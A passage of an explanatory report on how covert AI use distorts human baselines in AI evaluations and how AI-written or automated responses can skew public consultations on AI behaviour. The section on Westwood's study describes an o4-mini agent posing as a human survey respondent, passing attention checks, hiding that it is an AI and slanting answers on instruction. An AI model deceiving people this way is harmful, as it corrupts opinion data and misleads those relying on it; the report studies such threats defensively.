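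A little covert AI use can substantially lower a measured uplift ratio, because each covert user raises the control group's low average. If AI multiplies accuracy by R and a fraction c of the control group covertly uses it, the measured ratio is R / (1 − c + cR). A measured ratio of 4.16 would correspond to a true ratio of about 5.0 if c were 5%, and 6.4 if c were 10%. Nothing suggests that c was that high here. But a ratio is a poor measure for a study whose control group may include covert AI users, because the distortion is worst when the true uplift is largest.

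The same study shows why it helps to label baselines carefully. On four sets of questions, the researchers also had scores from experts, who could use anything except language models and colleagues. Novices with AI beat these experts on three of the four sets. This compares novices with AI to experts without it, and experts with AI might well have outscored both groups.

### When people refuse to work without AI

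Even if nobody cheats, a no-AI condition can fail because people avoid being assigned to it. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had this problem with software developers.

In an experiment from February to June 2025, METR found that allowing AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and described it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR then randomly marked each task "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long it took.

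This time AI seemed to help a little. With AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and believes the true speed-up was probably larger, mainly because developers had come to expect so much from AI tools that this affected who took part and which tasks they submitted.

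More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One from the first study told METR they would like to help but "I really like using AI!" Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had marked "AI disallowed", and one finished none of these tasks.

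Each of these habits removes the cases where AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, for an average of 30%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with 50% savings, the measured average falls to about 23%. If the developer withholds all of them, it falls to 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part regardless of AI. Timing the work had become harder too, since developers who ran several AI agents at once would do something else while they waited.

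This selection problem is easy to confuse with covert AI use because both make AI look less useful. Covert use mixes AI-assisted times into the no-AI times. In METR's experiment, the no-AI times could all have been recorded without AI, but they came from a shrinking set of tasks that people didn't mind doing by hand. A log of AI use would help detect covert use but not selection, because a task that nobody submitted leaves no record. Strict enforcement could even replace covert use with selection, if people who would have cheated stay away instead.

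Any estimate of how much the missing tasks matter is a guess. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed METR's data and found a speed-up of about 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a speed-up of roughly 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but AI could still have saved more time on the missing tasks than on any in the data, for example by cutting a task from 20 hours to two, a 90% saving.

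METR is considering several redesigns. Shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would ease that problem too, but it would make recruitment even harder and give less precise results. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to work without AI but don't provide a randomised comparison.

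### Barring AI from only part of the task

Some recent evaluations let participants use AI for everything except the skill being tested. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. They gave the same eight problems to the models and to 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they didn't have to write code. A coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 carried out every experiment for both experts and models, without being told which it was working for.

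This rule suits the question well because it doesn't disadvantage experts who code slowly without AI, and it removes one reason to break the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid the experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours first, which made the baseline stronger than if they had started without preparation. To reach the same results, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

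An expert could still have asked a chatbot privately what to try next, and the instructions sent to the coding agent would look much the same. This would matter more than usual because the baseline for each problem is the best human attempt. If each expert had a 20% chance of secretly consulting a chatbot, then with three experts per problem, the average here, at least one would have done so on 49% of the problems. That attempt would probably become the baseline if the advice helped, and would be ignored if it hurt.

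There is no sign that the experts used AI. If they had, the human baseline would be too high and Opus 5.5's lead over unaided experts would be larger than 2.3, so the headline finding would still hold. However, some models that scored just below the experts might have scored above unaided experts.

A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, including the expert's time and computing. At that price, few testers can afford enough participants to keep one rule-breaker from distorting the baseline.

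### What baseline reports leave out

Readers of an evaluation can rarely check any of this. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models.

Benchmark reports often omit basic details about human baselines, apart from any question of AI use. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

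Kang and colleagues then showed how much such details can change a comparison by having people answer the same 960 questions under different conditions. People averaged 67% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first group, but only six beat the second. That 14-point difference is larger than the nine points that 30% covert use added in the earlier example, so reporting the time limit matters more than worrying about chatbots. Still, the two problems add up, and readers can't separate their effects if the protocol is missing.

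Reporting standards have begun to cover AI use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes provisional advice on uplift studies. It warns that control participants may use chatbots "after hours" and that AI can also reach them through search engines and AI-written web pages. It mentions one way to define a clean control group: allow only "2023 level online resources". This is more an aim than a procedure, since giving participants the web as it was in 2023 would require building a copy.

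In their 33 guidelines, Kelly and colleagues go further, asking researchers to define in advance what counts as following the rules, record AI use with activity logs or screen recordings, and compare dropout between the groups. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. The heavy monitoring might also drive away the sort of people METR has trouble recruiting.

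Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested gentler measures, such as an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay. Researchers can then estimate c and check whether the AI use changes the result. An amnesty probably works better than asking during the study, when participants could lose money by answering honestly, but they may still be embarrassed to admit it. Several interviewees thought it was better to make the rules worth following than to rely on detection.

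Most reports would need only a few more sentences to be useful, covering which tools participants could use, how the researchers enforced those limits, how many participants broke the rules or dropped out, and how the result changes without them. Hong and colleagues report all of these.

### The case for measuring people and AI together

Some researchers think testers should stop trying to measure people without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that software engineers who have come to depend on AI can no longer provide a clean measurement of unaided work, even if they follow every rule. It compares today's engineers with modern steel, which picks up traces of radioactivity left in the air by atomic tests in the 1940s and 1950s. Makers of sensitive instruments therefore salvage older steel from sunken warships.

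This error has the opposite effect from covert AI use, making a model look more capable than it is. METR and others rate some tasks by how long they take a person. In the post's illustration, a task that took an engineer eight hours in 2024 takes 20 hours in 2026 without AI, so a model that completes it gets credit for a 20-hour task. The figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much slower engineers have become. If some participants are out of practice and others secretly use AI, the two errors could partly cancel, but a tester could not tell by how much.

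The post proposes "cyborg evals", which compare people using the current generation of AI with people using the next one. People are happy to take part, and the comparison is closer to how people now work. A follow-up post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, estimates that testing a new model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost around $10,000. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), which looks at AI evaluation more broadly, argues that tests which pit models against people steer developers towards replacing workers. It points out that tests for dangerous misuse already measure a person and a model together, since the worry is about what a person could do with the model's help.

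These are good arguments for adding the measurement, which is the more useful one for many purposes. For example, a company deciding whether to buy a newer coding assistant wants to know how much it improves on the one its engineers already have.

Measuring teams doesn't eliminate contamination, though, because participants assigned the older model could secretly use the newer one. The same formula applies, with c as the share who do. These participants have less reason to cheat, because they already have a decent tool. But the difference between two successive models is usually smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so researchers need more participants to detect it.

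The AI-assisted baseline can also stop being informative about people. In chess, according to *Cyborg evals*, a person with a computer could beat the best computers around 2005, but by 2017 the person added nothing. Similarly, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that on some of the biology questions, models alone often beat novices who were using them. The team's score is then largely the model's score, lowered by some human mistakes.

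### Decisions that still need an unaided figure

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's model raises novices' scores by five points, and a developer adds extra safeguards only if a model raises scores by 15 points over the previous one. After four years, novices score 20 points higher than they would without AI, yet no model has come near the threshold. To decide whether AI as a whole has made some kind of harm too easy, governments and developers need to know what people can do without AI.

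They need a different figure to decide whether to release one more model. If anyone can already download a model that is almost as helpful, withholding the new one prevents little harm, so the right comparison is with people who have the existing models. Neither baseline can replace the other, and if a report gives only one, readers may use it for both decisions.

Oversight also depends on a baseline measured without AI help, because people who consult a model tend to miss its errors. Developers need to know how many errors reviewers catch on their own, and neither an AI-assisted score nor a contaminated one measures that.

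If a company has to switch its AI off, perhaps because it has found that a coding agent can't be trusted, it needs to know how fast its engineers work without AI now. Engineers who have been working with AI are the right people to test for this purpose, because their results will include any loss of practice.

Baselines recorded before chatbots existed are free of covert chatbot use and can help with some of these decisions. They may be the best evidence available of whether a model can do what skilled people used to do alone. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests using them as a fixed unit, "2022-unassisted-engineer hours", so that results from different years stay comparable.

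Few such records exist, and they are becoming less useful. The follow-up post notes that the old tasks no longer reflect current work and that models can now do many of them alone. A task that has been public for years may also be in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. Old records also often lack the details needed to reproduce them. On one image benchmark with a published human score of 99%, Kang and colleagues' participants never averaged above 61%, even on an easier version with two answer choices. Their participants couldn't zoom in on small details. The original participants perhaps could, but the published report doesn't make this clear.

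Testers could use old records to adjust new baselines by having people repeat some of the old tasks under supervision, without AI. If a task took engineers eight hours in 2022 and takes today's engineers ten, testers could divide today's unaided times on new tasks by 1.25 to estimate how long those tasks would have taken in 2022. This assumes that loss of practice slows people by about the same proportion on every task, which is doubtful, and that the two groups of engineers were otherwise equally skilled. It also requires finding people willing to work without AI and making sure that they do.

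## AI-written responses in public consultations on AI behaviour

Public consultations on how AI should behave are meant to collect people's own views. If a respondent copies a chatbot's answer, the developer learns only how a chatbot answers, which the developer could have checked directly. Copying is less of a problem when raters answer factual questions, because the copied answer may still be correct.

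Developers say they consult the public mainly to learn what people prefer and to give the rules legitimacy, meaning that people who dislike a rule still have reason to accept how it was made. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the view that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran an early consultation with Anthropic, argued that public input is crucial because AI will shape how people work and communicate. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

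### Three consultations

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the consultation that Anthropic and CIP held in 2023. They recruited about 1,000 American adults through the survey company PureSpectrum. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own, and they submitted 275 statements about how a chatbot should behave. Polis sorted them into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

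group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 agreeing) × (share of group 2 agreeing)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements by hand, so repeating an idea gave it no extra weight. They also rewrote each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model then used these instructions to produce AI feedback for training. The resulting chatbot did about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

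OpenAI's consultation in 2025 had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four model-written answers to each, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Where they differed, a researcher or another model drafted changes to the document. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of these changes without needing the participants' approval.

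Anthropic's survey, the newest comparable effort, is much larger but less directly connected to any model's rules. It reached 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 through the online panel of the polling company YouGov. Respondents chose from lists of hopes, fears and policies. Anthropic says it wants the public's views to inform AI development, but does not say that these answers changed any rule for Claude. It had also used an AI system to interview 81,000 Claude users.

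Neither company's published account of its survey includes a rule on whether participants could use a chatbot, nor does the main text of *Collective Constitutional AI*. Nobody has shown that AI-written responses affected any of the three consultations.

### Who is behind the response

A real person may write an opinion and have a chatbot polish it. The polishing doesn't affect their vote or ranking, or their standing to take part. But the text becomes less reliable evidence of their views, because the British experiment described earlier found that AI help made writers seem more extreme and more confident than they were. This would matter in OpenAI's process, where a model read participants' explanations to judge whether they supported a proposed change.

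If a person lets the chatbot choose the opinion they submit, the developer gets a guess about what people in general think instead of that person's view. As with the citizens' panel discussed earlier, any loss of legitimacy depends on whether the person still made a decision. Voters often follow a party's or a union's recommendation, and their ballots still count.

One person might also submit many AI-written responses. Each could express that person's sincere view, but they would be counted as if they were hundreds of people. The count would no longer accurately measure opinion or give everyone an equal say. Organised campaigns did this with form letters long before chatbots. Officials could spot identical letters and treat them as one campaign, but a chatbot can word every letter differently.

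An automated respondent that isn't answering for a real participant has no opinion to report and no claim to be heard. People run such respondents either to collect the participation fee or to change the result. Operators who only want the fee don't care what the answers are, so the answers reflect the model's own leanings, while campaigners choose answers that support the result they want.

These distinctions matter less when a consultation is collecting arguments instead of counting how many people hold each view. A good objection to a rule is just as good if a chatbot wrote it, and officials need to consider it only once, however many people submit it.

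Legitimacy also depends on how much power the participants had to begin with. Coyne argues that a representative group has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by it. OpenAI kept the final decision, so its participants were mostly supplying evidence. Anthropic's 2023 process came closer to a vote, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule, though the consensus score gave a smaller group some protection.

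### A majority that flips

Suppose 48% of people support a rule that chatbots should refuse to discuss a certain subject. A developer collects 1,000 responses, but 20% of them come from a model that supports the rule 80% of the time. The count shows

0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 80% = 54.4%

The consultation now shows majority support for a rule that only a minority of people want. The usual margin of error for 1,000 responses is about three points, so the developer would conclude with some confidence that most people want the rule. Measured support rises above one half once more than 6.25% of responses are AI-written, which is well below 20%.

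A larger survey reduces sampling error but not the bias from AI-written responses. Anthropic's survey has a national margin of error of only 0.6 points, but if 2% of its responses came from a model with the leaning in this example, they would shift the result by 0.64 points, which is more than the margin of error.

Model-written responses are much less likely to reverse a lopsided result. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of people wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. The true figure could be below half only if more than 42% of the responses came from a model that always answered yes.

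AI-written responses would affect OpenAI's process differently, because it looked for changes where people and its model disagreed. If a fifth of the rankings had come from a chatbot that agreed with the model 95% of the time, the measured agreement of 80% would mean that the other participants agreed with the model only about 76% of the time. The chatbot's rankings would have hidden some of the disagreements OpenAI was looking for and made its existing rules look more popular than they were.

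### Agreement that nobody reached

Group-aware consensus is supposed to favour statements that appeal to both groups, but an agreeable model can undermine this. In the table, two statements start with the same score, and then a model that agrees with everything casts 30% of the votes in each group.

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Score from people alone | Score with 30% model votes |
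|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly popular with both groups | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Popular with one, divisive in the other | 98% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Both scores rise, which makes the public look more united than it is. The more divisive statement also moves ahead, because the model's votes raise support in one group from 50% to 65%, while support in the other group was already near the maximum. Anthropic's researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had enough ideas, so a change in the order could change which statements went into the list.

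Automated respondents could also have the opposite effect if they voted alike and differently from everyone else, because Polis might sort them into a group of their own. The score multiplies support across groups, so if that group unanimously rejected a statement, the statement's score would fall to zero, however much the real participants liked it.

Vague wording can produce false consensus even when only people vote. People who disagree about how AI should answer nearly every controversial question could all accept "AI should balance openness with respect for others", and chatbots readily write statements like that. *Collective Constitutional AI* found little polarisation in the votes and took this as a hopeful sign of common ground, but also acknowledged that people may agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. Chatbot-written statements would make that problem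 worse, particularly since people using the same few chatbots tend to submit similar ideas.

### An automated survey respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether a program could pass as a survey participant. He gave OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented age, education, income and home state, a memory of its earlier answers, and about 500 words of general instructions. The program read each page, paused for a realistic time, and typed its answers one key at a time with occasional typos.

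The program passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions that survey companies use to catch people who aren't reading, with only ten errors in 6,000 attempts. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed it as an AI, such as reciting the US Constitution. A two-sentence instruction was enough to change its political answers. In a question about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share was 38.3% without the instruction, 97.3% when the program was told to favour Republicans, and 1% when it was told to favour Democrats. It reported a plausible mix of party affiliations in all three cases.

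Westwood then calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls were very close and had an average of about 1,600 respondents. At five cents per response, the price given in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), that would have cost no more than $2.60. Nobody infiltrated these polls, and Westwood points out that an attacker would also need accounts on the survey panels and would have to be selected for the poll. He thinks polls that recruit people by random phone number or postal address are probably immune.

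Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying on a commercial panel, which tracks participants' devices and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code and for treating people who use a chatbot and fully automated respondents as one problem. This is a good distinction, and the lack of evidence about real panels was a serious gap. One member of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

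A study funded by Prolific found little sign of automated respondents outside Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test the detector.

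The most informative evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' October 2026 paper, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught AI agents without catching many humans. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people looking up answers or pasting text.

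Responses that failed the tests rated using AI to complete online surveys as more ethical than those that passed did, with averages of 2.47 and 1.04. Mechanical Turk participants seemed much more tolerant of the practice than people surveyed in person (2.33 against 0.86), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses. A developer asking the public how AI should behave could easily have the same problem.

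The tests caught every agent built by outside experts who didn't know what the tests were. An expert who knew them built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common, because they would lose money. This is less reassuring about campaigns than about people who cheat for the fee, since a campaign could buy 52 responses at that price for $324, if it could get the accounts.

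In consultations that use paid panels, people who consult a chatbot are probably a bigger problem than agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss such people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been moving their own notes, but the figure is far above Prolific's 6% for suspected agents.

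### What has happened in government consultations

Government consultations are usually open to anyone, so they are easier to flood. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing it. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick.

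According to the campaigners' statement in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026), agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or known about the message. The statement also mentions similar allegations in North Carolina. Three denials don't establish how many of the 20,000 comments were fake, and other senders may have agreed with the message and welcomed the supplied wording. It is also unclear whether the comments changed any board member's vote.

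A British case that became public in October 2026 is larger, but AI's role in it is doubtful. In 2023 the health department consulted the public about smoking and youth vaping and received 118,756 responses. It classified 90,835 of them, or 76%, as coming from bots. Almost all opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) announced the research that documented this. The researchers believe it is the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation, according to Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026).

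Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that none of the flagged responses, which headlines called AI bots, contained any written text, and that all but two answered just three multiple-choice questions. A simple script could have done that without a language model. The researchers could not check the department's classification or find out who was responsible. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. If it had counted them, at least three-quarters of all responses would have opposed the restrictions, even if all the other 27,921 respondents had supported the restrictions.

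Both cases involved a commercial interest in the outcome. Rules for chatbots could attract the same kind of campaign once companies or political groups believe a consultation will change the rules. The three AI consultations recruited their participants, so nobody could have sent them 20,000 emails. A developer would lose that protection by opening a consultation to the whole public, even though doing so would seem more democratic.

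### Who gains from AI help

A ban on AI would also shut out some people who may need a chatbot's help to answer properly, such as a carer with ten free minutes, someone who writes in a second language, or a person who finds typing painful. OpenAI's consultation excluded everyone who couldn't read English, which is most of the world's population, and good machine translation would have let many of them take part. More people are already using such help to deal with British public bodies. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that AI has made complaints easier to submit, though the bodies are struggling with the volume.

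Models can also help a group reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the "Habermas Machine", a system that small groups in Britain used to discuss political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to choose one. Members then criticised the statement, the first model revised it, and members rated the result.

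The experiments involved 5,734 people. When a human mediator wrote a competing statement for the group, members preferred the model's 56% of the time. They also found the model's statements clearer and less biased, and members' views moved closer together during the process. The successful statements took account of the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's position. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the model would beat a professional mediator. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

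The participants knew what the model was for, wrote the opinions it worked from, and judged its statements, so the researchers had good evidence that the agreement was real. If participants had secretly let chatbots write their opinions and criticisms, the model would have been finding common ground among chatbot responses. The model also produces a statement that a group can accept, which doesn't show how many people held each view at the start.

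### Checking who is speaking

The main safeguards protect against different kinds of AI use, and each makes it harder for some people to take part.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it still allows | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Repeat responses and invented people | Real people letting a chatbot answer | People without documents, or afraid to have their name linked to an opinion |
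| Live interview | The above, and most pasted answers | Reading a chatbot's answer from a screen | People with irregular hours or difficulty hearing or speaking |
| In-person assembly | Nearly all covert use during the meeting | Opinions formed with a chatbot beforehand | Carers, shift workers and people who cannot travel |

Identity checks are the obvious choice for an open consultation, where repeat and automated responses are the main threat. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most research platforms do little to verify that participants are human. But identity checks conflict with privacy. Anthropic's 2023 consultation deliberately collected no names and identified people only by a random code. A panel company could check identities and pass on only the code, but participants would have to trust the company.

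Checking for AI-written responses shouldn't distract from ordinary fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who trade Mechanical Turk accounts and fill in surveys they don't qualify for. An identity check would catch some of them, but not someone who has bought a verified account.

Interviews are a better way to find out whether a person holds the opinion they gave, because the interviewer can ask for a reason or an example. Human interviewers are expensive, but Anthropic's AI interviewer made 81,000 interviews affordable. However, an AI interviewer may influence the answers, and participants could reply with text from another model.

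In-person assemblies offer the strongest protection and have the best claim to legitimacy, provided that organisers choose members at random and pay for travel, childcare and interpreters. However, they are poor at measuring close divisions of opinion. With 100 members, the margin of error is about ten points, which is too wide to distinguish 48% support for the rule in the earlier example from 54.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between supervised answers and an online survey of 1,000 people, a developer would need to question more than 900 people under supervision. It could then use the supervised answers alone.

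An assembly makes more sense for deciding what a rule should say, while a large survey with verified participants is better for learning how many people agree with it. In the survey, a developer could let people use AI to translate the questions or dictate their answers, but ask them to record their choice before a chatbot helps them explain it. That would keep most of the people whom a ban on AI use would exclude, and the developer would know which parts of a response might not be in the participant's own words.
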